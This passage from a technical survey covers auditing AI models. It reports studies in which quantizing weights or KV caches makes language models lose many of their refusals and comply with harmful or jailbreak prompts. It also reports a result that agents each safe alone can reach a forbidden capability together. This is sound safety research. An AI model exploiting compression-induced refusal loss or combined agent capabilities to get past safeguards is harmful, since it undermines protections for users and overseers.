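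Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested eleven models of 3.8 to 72 billion parameters with 1,894 prompts and measured the share of each original model's refusals that turned into compliance. Qwen 2.5 7B lost 90% of its refusals with a 4-bit KV cache, while Gemma 2 9B lost 0.8% with 3 bits and 92% with 2 bits. They found no low bit width that was safe for all models. Losses also differed between formats with the same number of bits. In vLLM, a widely used serving program, Qwen lost 30% of its refusals with one 8-bit format and 7% with another, compared with 0.2% in a simulation with evenly spaced 8-bit values.

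### Why quality scores do not show whether safety survived

Providers often check a compressed model only with quality scores. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested this practice on 51 combinations of six models and various weight formats. In nine of them, quality rose or fell by no more than 2 points, while the refusal rate fell by at least 10 points. Seven of the nine were among the eleven that used AWQ or GPTQ, two common 4-bit methods.

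The table compares changes in quality and safety from all three papers. BERTScore measures how similar an answer is to a reference text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better.

| Model | What was compressed | Quality | Safety behaviour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Weights, GPTQ | BERTScore up 8.5 points | Refusal rate down 68 points | Kadadekar |
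| Llama 3.2 3B | Weights, AWQ | BERTScore down 0.8 points | Refusal rate down 23 points | Kadadekar |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Weights, 4-bit rounding to nearest | Perplexity up 4% | Compliance with jailbreaks down 10 points | Kaya |
| Mistral 7B | Cache, 4 bits | Perplexity up 3% | 15% of refusals lost | Xu and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 | Cache, 3 bits | Perplexity rises to 31 | 1.7% of refusals lost | Xu and colleagues |

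The two results for Llama 3.2 3B are in opposite directions, although they come from different prompts as well as different formats. The largest loss also depends on how one counts refusals. It was 68 points in Kadadekar's direct measure, but no change exceeded 57 points when a language model judged the answers.

Quality scores can miss a loss of refusals because they are averages, while a refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens of a reply. Suppose the probability of one token in a 1,000-token text falls from 90% to 10%. Perplexity rises by only 0.2%, but if that token starts a refusal, the model will now usually comply. Quality tests also consist mainly of ordinary text and tasks, which contain little that a model would refuse.

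Xu and colleagues add a geometric explanation. Refusal depends on a few directions among the thousands of dimensions of a model's activations. If the signal energy per dimension in those directions is α times the average, and the rounding noise is spread evenly, then

signal-to-noise ratio for refusal = α · overall signal-to-noise ratio.

They argue that an α between 0.001 and 0.01 would explain the losses they observed. With an α of 0.01, an overall ratio of 1,000 leaves a ratio of only 10 for refusal. In experiments with compressed weights, however, neither Kaya nor Kadadekar could predict from the refusal direction which copies would behave differently.

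Until someone finds a reliable predictor, the auditor has to test each compressed version directly. Kaya recommends giving the original and the compressed copy the same prompts, with an 8-bit copy as a control. The evidence on weights comes from models with at most about 7 billion parameters, so the size of the effect on the largest models is uncertain.

### Certificates for compressed models and caches

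Several groups have tried to replace such measurements with guarantees. Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026), in *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*, apply the margin condition to changes in a quantized model's last layer. They choose a set of weights that may change and calculate the most that these changes can move each token's score. If the winning token's limit plus the competitor's limit is less than the margin between them for every competitor, no combination of these changes alters the prediction.

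Under this condition, any combination of 50,623 weights in the last layer of GPT-2, an older language model, can change sign without altering a prediction on 23,735 listed contexts. The guarantee needs no sampling but covers only those contexts. For two larger models, Eamaz and Soltanalian tested 8,192 independently drawn texts each. Their upper bound on the probability that any permitted combination changes a prediction on a new text is 0.12% to 0.29%, depending on the model and the cache format. The tests cover only short continuations. Those for OLMoE, one of the two models, had eight steps, and the model generated its own text in only four of them.

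The certificates compare each compressed model before and after the permitted changes. They do not show that it behaves like the uncompressed model the auditor examined. Eamaz and Soltanalian also derive bounds on a model's average prediction loss, but these bounds have the same weakness as perplexity.

Other certificates limit the error in individual attention calculations. Calver (2026), in *Runtime-Certified Bounded-Error Quantized Attention*, describes software that keeps the original, uncompressed cache in main memory, which takes about 17 GB for 128,000 tokens in Llama 3.1 8B. At every step, the software calculates an error bound for each attention head, a unit that performs one such calculation, and it can repeat the calculation with the original cache when necessary. By default, it reports the total error from compressed values but does not enforce a limit on it. The bound also excludes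 differences from the usual program, which performs the same operations in a different order. Calver explicitly does not guarantee the quality of the model's answers.

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WitCert*, bound how much attention moves from some tokens to others because of compression. Let p̃_t be the share of attention that token *t* receives with the compressed cache, and c_t a limit on the change in its attention score. With A = Σ p̃_t · exp(c_t), the share of attention that moves is at most

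½(A² − 1).

If every c_t is 0.05, the formula gives 5.3%. If every c_t is 0.6, it gives 116%, which guarantees nothing. Wei and colleagues first used a different formula, which passed 32,256 checks but was wrong. Those checks compared averages over many queries, but for a single query the true value could be almost eight times the supposed limit.

They offer the bound in two versions. The deterministic version holds for every query, including those that arise while the model generates text freely, but it is too loose to guarantee anything for 1-bit and 2-bit caches. The probabilistic version requires an 8-bit format with randomized rounding and may fail in 1% of requests. In tests on three models and about 50 documents, with contexts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the probabilistic version certified the compressed cache at 54% to 81% of steps. A deterministic bound of the kind they attribute to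 Calver certified it at 12% to 52%.

The proof of the probabilistic version does not cover free-running generation. It assumes that the queries are independent of the random rounding, which is true when a model reads a given text. When the model generates text, each query depends on earlier outputs and therefore on earlier rounding errors. Wei and colleagues found no violation in 1,000 free-running requests and conclude that the violation rate is below 0.3%. But these requests were 50 prompts, each run with 20 random seeds. If violations depended mainly on the prompt, there would be only 50 independent observations, and the upper limit would be 6%.

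The certificate in *Read What Matters* (2026) covers even less, since it applies to one fixed cache and one query. Calculating it requires the uncompressed cache, so it is an offline check that a provider couldn't compute from the compressed data while answering.

These attention certificates are all local, and small local errors can accumulate. When Wei and colleagues compressed the cache of a 28-layer model one layer at a time, compressing any single layer caused no loss in the test results, but compressing all the layers together could. To prove that a model still refuses after compression, someone would have to bound the combined error in the final scores and show that the margin is large enough at every token of the reply.

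## Which guarantees survive an update or a change in the population?

An audit result applies to one version of a model and one population of inputs. If the insurer updates its model slightly, or starts to receive slightly different claims, the result is still useful, because a small change can make it wrong by only a limited amount.

### Two bounds and a budget

Suppose the insurer replaces its model *h* with an updated model *h′*, and the two disagree on a fraction η of claims from *D*. If *h′* errs on a claim, then either *h* errs on it too or the two models disagree about it. Adding the probabilities of these two events gives

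error(h′) ≤ error(h) + η.

For the demographic parity gap, let π₁ and π₀ be the shares of claims that come from women and men, and η₁ and η₀ the fractions of decisions that change within each group. Then η = π₁η₁ + π₀η₀. A group's approval rate can change by at most the fraction of its decisions that change, so the gap grows by at most η₁ + η₀. If π_min is the smaller of the two shares,

η₁ + η₀ ≤ (π₁η₁ + π₀η₀) / π_min = η / π_min.

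If half the claims come from women, an update that changes 1% of decisions can widen the gap by up to 2 points. If one group files only 10% of the claims, the limit is 10 points, which is reached when all the changes affect that group and go in the same direction.

The bound for artificial claims that differ from real ones also applies when the population changes from *D* to *D′*. The error rate is the probability of an event, namely that the model's decision is wrong, and no event's probability can change by more than the total variation distance τ between the two populations, so

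error on D′ ≤ error on D + τ.

Both distributions are over claims paired with their correct decisions. If a court rules that policies cover a type of damage insurers used to exclude, the population has changed in this sense, even if the same people file the same claims.

The bounds can be added together if each η refers to the population at the time of the update. The insurer's certificate for 10,000 claims had a limit of 5% and a sampling margin of 4 points. Suppose four updates follow, each changing 1% of decisions, and then the population changes, with τ = 3 points.

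| After this step | Guaranteed error rate |
|---|---|
| Error limit in the audit | 5% |
| Sampling margin of 4 points | 9% |
| Four updates of 1 point each | 13% |
| Change of population of 3 points | 16% |

The final guarantee is more than three times the limit. The actual error rate may still be 4%, since the bounds assume that every changed decision was right before and wrong afterwards. To check this, the auditor can run both versions on 10,000 unlabelled claims and ask experts about only the 100 or so on which the versions differ. If the update corrected 40 decisions and made 60 correct ones wrong, the error rate on the 10,000 claims rose by 0.2 percentage points instead of 1. The insurer can also compare each new version with the audited one instead of with its predecessor. Four updates that each change 1% of decisions may change only 2% altogether if later updates undo earlier changes.

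The distance τ is harder to measure. If the share of flood claims rises from 2% to 5%, τ is at least 3 points, and exactly 3 if nothing else has changed. But when claims have 20 input fields, a sample of realistic size cannot rule out other changes. The bound can also be far too high. If the model errs on 20% of flood claims and 4% of all others, this shift raises the error rate by only about half a point.

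### Auditing a class of updates

An auditor can say more about future versions if the company discloses what they may look like. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, start from such a disclosure. The company names a strategic class F, the set of models it may switch to. It also gives the auditor a random sample of inputs with the current model's decisions, but the auditor need not know what kind of model made them. The auditor then looks for models in F that would preserve the audited property. For the demographic parity gap μ, which Ajarra and Basu call statistical parity, these models form the prospect class

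P(F, ε) = { f in F : |μ(f) − μ(f\*)| ≤ ε },

where f\* is the model in F whose gap is closest to that of the audited model.

Suppose the insurer's current model has a gap of 3 points, and the insurer names five possible successors with gaps of 0.5, 2.6, 3.2, 4.9 and 8 points. The closest match is the model with the 3.2-point gap. If ε is 1 point, the prospect class contains this model and the one with the 2.6-point gap.

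The auditor has to estimate these gaps from a sample. Ajarra and Basu call F weakly auditable if, for every tolerance ε and error probability δ, a finite sample is enough to find one suitable successor. F is strongly auditable if the auditor can find the whole prospect class, which means listing only models with the right gap (correctness) and leaving none of them out (completeness).

Finite classes are weakly auditable because the auditor can run every candidate on the same sample. By Hoeffding's inequality, with *m* claims from each group, the probability that any of *k* estimated gaps is off by more than γ is at most 2k · exp(−mγ²). With γ set to 2 percentage points and an error probability of 5%, the auditor needs about 15,000 claims from each group for ten candidates and 26,500 for a thousand. Ajarra and Basu state that finite classes are strongly auditable too, but their proof assumes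 that the audited model belongs to F. Their two conditions also share one ε, so in practice the auditor would need a grey zone around it, as in an accuracy audit.

For infinite classes, Ajarra and Basu introduce the SP dimension, a variant of the VC dimension from learning theory. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the models in a class can produce every pattern of yes and no answers. The SP dimension is meant to count only patterns that treat the two groups differently. For example, a class might contain the models that approve everyone on one side of a straight line in a diagram of age and gender. Applied to two women and a man, these models can produce all eight patterns of approvals, so the VC dimension is 3. But the difference between the women's approval rate and the man's can take only five values: −1, −½, 0, ½ and 1. The SP dimension is therefore log₂ 5, or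 about 2.3.

According to Ajarra and Basu, a class is weakly auditable exactly when its SP dimension is finite, and the number of samples needed is roughly the SP dimension divided by ε². But the lower bound they prove in the appendix grows only with 1/ε. The SP dimension is also only a small improvement on the VC dimension. By their own formula for the number of patterns, it is at most one lower when both groups are represented, so it is infinite whenever the VC dimension is.

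| Permitted successors | Can the auditor find one suitable model? | Can the auditor find all of them? |
|---|---|---|
| A finite list | Yes | Yes, apart from borderline cases |
| An infinite class with finite VC dimension, such as linear models | Yes | Cannot list them, but can estimate their share |
| A class with infinite VC dimension | No, according to Ajarra and Basu | No |

The "no" in the middle column seems too pessimistic. Suppose F contains every possible model and claim amounts vary continuously. The auditor can estimate the current gap from the sample and then consider only models that approve claims below one cut-off for men and another for women. This small class contains a model with the required gap. But the auditor cannot identify all suitable models from a sample, because for any sample, F contains models that have the right gap on the sample and a very different one elsewhere.

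Ajarra and Basu estimate the share of suitable models in an infinite class, which they call the prospect ratio, by drawing models from the class at random. The estimate depends on how they draw the models, a choice they describe as largely arbitrary. In experiments, they considered replacing a logistic regression with a neural network or a random forest. In one case, only 7.5% of the sampled successors preserved the gap. With 1,000 samples, the estimated gap was off by 2.3 points on the COMPAS data and by 0.8 points on data about school students, both above the 0.5-point tolerance.

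A model in the prospect class need not be a good successor. The definition requires the gap to stay the same instead of setting an upper limit on it, so it excludes the insurer's fairest candidate, which has a gap of 0.5 points. It also sets no requirement for accuracy. If F contains a model that approves 70% of men and 67% of women at random, that model has the same gap as the current one, so it belongs to the prospect class.

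More importantly, the results hold only if the company truthfully discloses the prospect class F and then chooses its new model from it. If the insurer names linear models and later deploys a neural network, the audit's guarantees do not cover the network, and the theory provides no way to detect the switch.

Manipulation-proofness, the stricter requirement from Yan and Zhang's work, needs no such promise about the choice of successor, since the auditor can check any new model of the known class by repeating the old queries. Ajarra and Basu object that this leaves almost no room to improve the model, because answers that determine the gap precisely may nearly determine the whole model. For example, an insurer whose cut-off the auditor has located by repeated halving can hardly move it afterwards. Under Ajarra and Basu's rule, the same insurer could change most individual decisions as long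 as the gap stayed the same, but repeating the old queries would no longer show whether the gap had stayed the same.

### When small losses add up

A company could test every new version before release instead of relying on worst-case bounds. But if the test permits a small loss each time, the losses can accumulate. Researchers who compare new drugs with existing ones call this bio-creep. Each new drug is not much worse than the previous one, but after several rounds the latest may be much worse than the original.

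*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studied bio-creep in medical software. Until then, the US Food and Drug Administration had approved only "locked" algorithms. The agency had just proposed letting manufacturers release updates without a new review if they followed a protocol it had approved in advance. The proposal did not specify the tests such a protocol should contain.

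Feng and colleagues measure a diagnostic model by its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it detects, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. They call a new version acceptable relative to an older one if neither measure falls by more than ε and at least one rises. They set ε to 5 points in their simulations.

An obvious policy, called Reset, compares each new version with the most recently approved one. Suppose one version loses 2.5 points of specificity and gains 1.25 points of sensitivity, and the next gains 1.25 points of specificity and loses 2.5 points of sensitivity. Each is acceptable relative to its predecessor, but together they lower both measures by 1.25 points. After ten such pairs, the model has lost 12.5 points on both measures, even though every version correctly passed its test.

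Another policy, Baseline, compares every version with the original. This limits the total loss to ε, apart from test errors, but it lets a manufacturer give up all the improvements made since the original.

To prevent both problems, Feng and colleagues count an approval as bad if the new version is unacceptable relative to any version approved before it. Their BAC policy (for "bad approval count") limits the expected number of bad approvals in a window of recent rounds. In the simulations, the limit was 0.2 in a window of 15 rounds. The policy works as follows:

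1. The manufacturer proposes a version, and the policy assigns it an error level, the permitted probability of a wrong approval.
2. The version has to pass a test against every approved version, from the oldest to the latest. It fails as soon as it does not pass one of them.
3. The error levels in the window may add up to at most 0.2. Spread evenly, this is about 1.3% per version.
4. When a test leaves the window, its error level becomes available again.

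The tests in step 2 do not have to split the error level among them. An unacceptable version can be approved only if it wrongly passes the first test it should fail, so the error probability of that test limits the overall risk. Without a window, the policy would eventually use up its error budget and could approve no more versions.

A variant called BABR allows more errors for manufacturers that make real progress. It divides the number of bad approvals by one plus the number of new benchmarks, which are approved versions that have proved superior to the previous benchmark. Feng and colleagues count benchmarks instead of approvals because a manufacturer could otherwise increase the count by switching back and forth between two versions that are each acceptable relative to the other.

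The table shows the average specificity of the last approved version over 50 simulated runs. Sensitivity changed in almost the same way.

| Policy | Proposals get steadily worse | Proposals improve, then alternately decline and improve |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 78.7% | 69.7% |
| Baseline | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| Reset | 71.9% | 80.1% |
| BAC | 78.1% | 79.9% |
| BABR | 78.2% | 79.9% |

Reset did slightly better than BAC and BABR when the proposals included real improvements, but it allowed a loss of almost 7 points when the proposals steadily worsened. The stricter policies also delay good updates. When every proposal raised both measures by 4 points, all the updating policies ended at about 80%, but average specificity over the whole period was 77.0% with Reset, 75.7% with BABR and 75.3% with BAC.

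The guarantees of BAC and BABR assume a constant population. In one simulation, the ranking of the versions changed over time, so a version that looked better during its test could be worse later. BAC ended with a specificity of 63.2%, compared with 77.2% for the model without updates. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) designs approval policies for shifting populations. Feng and colleagues themselves doubt that an automatic policy can control errors indefinitely and still approve good updates quickly. They suggest that experts do a full review every couple of years and that the policy handle only the updates in between.

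### Monitoring after release

An auditor who keeps receiving correctly labelled claims after the release can track the error rate directly, even if the model or the population has changed. This requires no estimate of η or τ.

Repeating an ordinary test does not work, however. A test with a 5% false alarm rate, repeated every week on new claims, has a 93% chance of raising at least one false alarm within a year. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a test that limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitoring continues. Let R_S be the model's expected loss, such as its error rate, on the original (source) population, R_T the loss on the current (target) population, and ε_tol the increase that the auditor tolerates. The null hypothesis is

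R_T ≤ R_S + ε_tol.

The procedure has three steps:

1. From the original audit, the auditor calculates an upper limit U for R_S that is too low with probability at most δ/2.
2. After each new batch of labelled claims, the auditor calculates a lower limit L_t for R_T. The probability that any of these limits, at any time, is too high is at most δ/2.
3. The auditor raises the alarm as soon as L_t > U + ε_tol.

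If the null hypothesis is true and all the limits are correct, then L_t ≤ R_T ≤ R_S + ε_tol ≤ U + ε_tol, so there is no alarm. A false alarm requires at least one wrong limit, which has probability at most δ.

A simple way to construct L_t is to apply Hoeffding's inequality every week, with an error probability of (δ/2) / (t(t + 1)) in week *t*. These probabilities add up to δ/2 over all weeks. Podkopaev and Ramdas use tighter limits that adapt to the variance of the losses and can therefore detect a problem earlier.

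With the simple construction and δ = 5%, the insurer's observed error rate of 4% on 10,000 claims gives U = 5.4%. If the auditor tolerates an increase of one percentage point, an alarm requires L_t to exceed 6.4%. Suppose experts label 1,000 new claims a week. If the model now errs on 10% of them, the alarm comes in week 3. At 8% it takes 18 weeks, and at 7% more than three years. An error rate of 6% never triggers a correct alarm, because the original audit was too small to rule out an initial rate of 5%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also finds that the expected delay is shorter when the harmful increase in loss is larger.

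If the population drifts gradually, the test applies to the average loss since monitoring began. Months of good results can then hide a sudden decline. In the example, if the error rate stays at 4% for a year and then jumps to 10%, the alarm comes 57 weeks after the jump instead of 3. To avoid this delay, the auditor can start a new test at every time point and raise the alarm when any of the tests does. But each test can raise a false alarm, so this method no longer limits the probability of a false alarm over an unlimited period. The auditor can only choose the average time until one occurs. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) presents a method that also monitors the average loss with a limited false alarm rate and is designed to shorten the time to a correct alarm.

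The test's main advantage over the bound with τ is that it ignores harmless shifts. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's examples, the share of one class of inputs falls from 70% to 30%, so τ is 40 percentage points. The two classes are so far apart that a model that divides them at the midpoint errs on about 2.3% of inputs both before and after the shift. The bound would allow an error rate of 42%, while the test would rightly raise no alarm.

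The test requires a loss with a known maximum, because otherwise one very large loss that has not yet occurred could outweigh all the data. It also requires correct labels for a representative sample of claims, though these may arrive late. If the insurer learns the correct decision only when a policyholder appeals, the test will miss wrong denials that nobody contests.

Monitoring the demographic parity gap does not require correct labels, since the gap depends only on the decisions. Ajarra and Basu mention *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023), in which Chugg and colleagues treat the question of whether a model's gap exceeds a limit as a problem of hypothesis testing. In a betting test, the auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against the claim that the model is fair. To test whether the gap in favour of men exceeds 5 points, the auditor repeatedly draws one man's claim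 and one woman's. Let *Z* be 1 if the model approves only the man's claim, −1 if it approves only the woman's, and 0 otherwise. The average of *Z* is the gap. After each pair, the auditor multiplies the money by

1 + λ(Z − 0.05),

where λ, between 0 and 0.95, is a stake that the auditor chose before seeing the pair.

If the true gap is at most 5 points, this factor is at most 1 on average, so no betting strategy can make the money grow on average. Suppose the auditor stops and raises an alarm once the money reaches 20 units. The expected amount at that moment is still at most 1, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 1/20, or 5%, no matter how often the auditor looks. If the model approves 70% of men's claims and 55% of women's, a constant stake of 0.2 typically leads to an alarm after about 280 pairs.

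### Safe parts, unsafe whole

Some updates connect components without changing them. The combined error rate then has a predictable upper bound. If a program misreads 5% of claim forms and the decision model errs on 5% of correctly read ones, the two together err on at most 10%. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that another kind of safety claim has no such bound.

Spera describes an AI agent by its set of capabilities and by rules of the form "an agent with all the capabilities in *S* also gains those in *T*". The closure of a set *A*, written cl(*A*), contains every capability reachable from *A*. To calculate it, one starts with *A*, adds *T* for every rule whose *S* is already present, and repeats until nothing new appears. For a list *F* of forbidden capabilities, *A* is safe if cl(*A*) contains none of them.

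Three capabilities are enough to show that two safe sets can be unsafe together. Suppose one of the insurer's agents can change the bank account in a customer's file, and another can pay approved claims into the account on file. The forbidden capability is to send money to an account that the customer did not choose. The two agents can do this together but neither can do it alone, so an auditor who examines them separately finds both safe.

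The problem arises only if some rule requires several capabilities at once. If every rule has a single precondition, at least one of two agents can reach alone anything they can reach together. Spera analysed 900 multi-tool task examples from two public datasets and found joint preconditions in 42.6%. An automated rule identified many of these cases, and the figure measures only how often tools depend on each other, not how often combining them is dangerous.

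Spera acknowledges that security researchers have long known of attacks that combine harmless permissions. The theorem shows that an auditor cannot infer a whole system's safety from separate checks of its parts, but the auditor can still check the whole system. Calculating the closure takes time proportional to the size of the rule list, so an auditor who knows the rules can repeat the check whenever an agent gains a tool or a partner. Spera, who works at Minerva CQ, proposes such checks as a product of the theory, and a provisional patent covers the method.

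The result depends on a simplified model in which agents keep every capability they gain and share all of them when they work together. It therefore does not cover an operator who withdraws a permission after use or prevents two agents from exchanging data. A set of agents also counts as unsafe if it can reach a forbidden capability, however unlikely the agents are to use it. The auditor also has to know every rule. If nobody has listed the rule that connects the bank account tool with the payment tool, the two agents pass the check together as well as separately.

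## How long does an audit of a served model stay valid?

An insurer that trains its own model knows when the model changes. Many companies instead rent a language model from a provider, an AI company that runs the model on its own computers and answers requests addressed to a model name. If the insurer does this, the provider can change which model the name refers to without asking the insurer or its auditor.

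*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) describes how Chen, Zaharia and Zou queried OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023. Both models handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code very differently on the two dates, and OpenAI had not disclosed when or how it updated them. Some properties change less. In a later comparison, an early and a late version of GPT-3.5 gave largely consistent answers in tests of 18 managerial decision biases. Facchini asked what changes in a served model mean for an audit that someone already relies on.

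### Venture decisions on three dates

Facchini had language models act as venture capitalists. Each request contained a start-up pitch and the founder's name and university, and the model replied whether it would invest and how many euros. The 36 founder names signalled two genders and six origins. Each name appeared with three elite universities (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua) and three others (Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology), which made 216 profiles. A run consisted of 25 requests for each profile, or 5,400 in total.

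Facchini audited four models on 14 September 2025 and six models from five providers exactly a year later. In October 2026, Facchini tested five of those six again, along with Google's newer Gemini 3.8 Flash, each with six different pitches. The three rounds took 248,400 requests in total over 13 months.

All the models favoured founders from elite universities. Facchini does not claim that this premium is unfair, and chose it because it is large and common to all the models. Its size is given in euros and as Cohen's *d*:

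d = (average amount for elite founders − average amount for the others) / standard deviation of the amounts.

By convention, 0.2 counts as a small effect.

| Model audited in 2025 | What happened to it | Premium in September 2025 | Premium of its successor in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | Still available, but OpenAI will shut it down in January 2027 | €16,950 (d = 0.47) | €24,987 (d = 0.34) |
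| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | Google shut it down on 1 June 2026 | €32,141 (d = 0.42) | €21,051 (d = 0.41) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | The hosting company Together AI withdrew it from the service used for the audit on 14 May 2026 | €31,421 (d = 0.24) | €75,055 (d = 0.77) |
| Mistral Large 2411 | Mistral retired it on 31 May 2026 | €24,084 (d = 0.23) | €19,691 (d = 0.51) |

### Different behaviour under the same name

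GPT-4.1 was the only one of the four models that Facchini could audit again under its old name. The prompts were identical byte for byte, but the elite premium fell from €16,950 (d = 0.47) to €12,966 (d = 0.37), and a premium for French over White American names (d = 0.30) disappeared. Facchini repeated the audit five weeks later and found an elite premium of d = 0.38, almost the same as in September.

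Chance is an unlikely explanation for the overall change (p = 0.005 in a joint test of nine effects). But none of the nine changes is significant on its own once the test allows for the number of effects tested and for differences between the 36 names that the 5,400 answers cover.

Whether the 2025 audit was still valid depends on what it was supposed to establish. GPT-4.1 funded every founder in both years, so an auditor who measured the gap in approval rates would have reported zero both times. An auditor who tested only whether the elite premium exceeded d = 0.2 would also have reached the same conclusion both times. But the exact size of the premium and the finding about French names were out of date.

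Results for two newer models changed within weeks. The elite premium of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 in September 2026 to 0.88 in October, and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 0.34 to 0.17. GPT-5.6 Sol's premium had also risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of a single run. Facchini repeated the test only once per model, so it isn't clear whether the providers changed something or the models vary from run to run. An auditor should spread the original audit over several days to account for run-to-run variation, but only a new audit can account for a change by the provider.

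### Successors with the same bias in a different form

The elite premium was positive in all 16 runs with the original pitch, with *d* between 0.17 and 0.88. In the October tests with six pitches, it was significant in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch, and all three exceptions involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

The premium for elite founders changed more in size and form than in direction. DeepSeek's old model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others, and its successor funded them 33 points more often. But among founders who received money, the gap in funding amounts fell from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who checked only these amounts would have concluded that the bias had shrunk. Discrimination also changed form on ride-sharing platforms. After the platforms changed what drivers could see of a request, researchers no longer found discrimination when drivers accepted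 rides but found it when they cancelled them.

For Mistral, whether the gap shrank depends on the unit. It fell by about €4,400, but *d* more than doubled because the successor's amounts varied much less (a standard deviation of €39,000 instead of €106,000).

All four successors differed from their predecessors in the overall pattern of effects. But Facchini measured the two models in three of the pairs a year apart, so part of the difference may have other causes. Facchini measured both models in the OpenAI pair on the same day, and their difference in the elite premium was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

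The study is also limited to one task, and its only named author developed the theory after collecting the data from the first two dates. No record shows which model produced the answers from 2025. For GPT-4.1, the only evidence of this is the program that sent the requests.

### Evidence anchoring

According to Facchini, audit results expire through version drift (the same model is served differently) and product drift (the model is replaced or withdrawn). Version drift occurred in July 2026, when Anthropic redeployed its model Fable 5 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights. Google has answered requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash since 8 October 2026, which is product drift. An auditor who sees only a model's answers often can't tell which kind of drift has happened, so Facchini claims only that GPT-4.1's behaviour changed and doesn't say why.

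The theory of evidence anchoring concerns two questions: whether a property belongs to one model or to a whole class of models, and who decides when the model changes. For the case of a shared property and a rented model, it makes four propositions:

1. **Class persistence.** A property that belongs to the whole class persists when the provider changes the model.
2. **Object-bound expiry.** Evidence about one particular model expires through version drift or product drift, whether or not the property persists.
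3. **Unobservable expiry.** Neither the company that relies on the audit nor the regulator can tell from the evidence or the model's answers when it has expired, and no provider has to announce it.
4. **Misanchored accountability.** The company therefore has to answer for a model it does not control, with evidence about a model that may no longer be in use.

The experiments support class persistence only for a property that Facchini selected because all the models were likely to share it. They provide little evidence about less common properties, such as a preference for one group of names. Facchini suggests auditing a whole class of models instead of one, but such an audit would mainly establish the direction of a bias. If a law set a limit of d = 0.5, for instance, only some of the audited models would comply, so a regulator would still have to test each one.

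It is harder for an auditor to tell when an audit has expired through version drift than through product drift. The providers published dates for the retirements and for Google's redirect, although only on their websites. They rarely give dates for changes in how they serve an unchanged model. OpenAI says only that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can affect the answers.

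### What the providers promise

To find out how much warning a customer gets, Facchini examined 43 passages from the documentation, policies and contracts of the five providers and Together AI. One person classified them with the help of a language model.

Before retiring a generally available model, OpenAI and Mistral promise six months' notice, Anthropic 60 days, and Together AI two to three weeks, or three days for a redirect. Google states no minimum for stable versions. Facchini could compare promised and actual notice in two cases, and in both the provider gave half of what it had promised. OpenAI announced the shutdown of GPT-4.1 three months ahead, and Mistral gave the same notice for the model it retired.

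Customers can do little about this, because these notice periods appear in documentation that the provider can edit at any time. None of the contracts guarantees a stable model, and all of them let the provider change or discontinue the service. Several providers offer "pinned" names that are supposed to refer to one fixed version. Only Anthropic promises without restrictions that the model itself will stay fixed, and its promise excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings.

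If notice of a successor model triggered a new audit, the notice period would only have to be long enough for the auditor to examine that model. Three months would be enough for an audit that takes a few weeks, but three days would not. Facchini's objection that no notice period covers the year between two audits applies only if audits take place at fixed yearly intervals.

### When the law calls for a new audit

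Under New York City's Local Law 144, an employer can rely on a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year, even if the provider changes the model during that time. If the provider changes the model once a year at a random time, the employer will be using an outdated result for half the year on average. The advantage of a fixed interval is that the next audit takes place even if nobody has noticed a change.

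Illinois also requires yearly audits, but of the developer. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. Illinois is the first US state to require independent safety audits of the most capable models, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The act takes effect in January 2027, and the audits begin in January 2028. They apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

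The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has followed the act, including by keeping to its published plan for managing catastrophic risks. A finding about these procedures can remain true through many model updates, but it does not show how often a particular model errs. The developer must also publish a report before it releases a new or "substantially modified" model. The act lets each developer explain in its plan how it decides which modifications are substantial. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later violations.

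The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system when the system undergoes a "substantial modification". Article 3 counts a change as substantial if the initial assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. This rule is partly circular, because a company often has to test the system again to find out whether a change affected compliance. A company that rents its model from another provider may not know that the model has changed. Article 72 requires the company to monitor its system for as long as the system is in use, but Facchini reads the Act as setting no notice period for changes to the underlying model.

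The US Food and Drug Administration can approve changes in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance for medical devices that use AI. The FDA first finalized it in December 2024, as King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024) reports. The manufacturer submits a plan with three parts:

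- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

In the December 2024 version, the FDA divides the protocol into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures.

If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new submission. The manufacturer must follow the plan exactly, and any other change still requires a new submission, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). The device must also keep its intended use, according to Healthcare Dive. The FDA has already authorized devices with such plans. Small losses in performance could add up over many approved updates, depending on which earlier versions the protocol uses for comparison.

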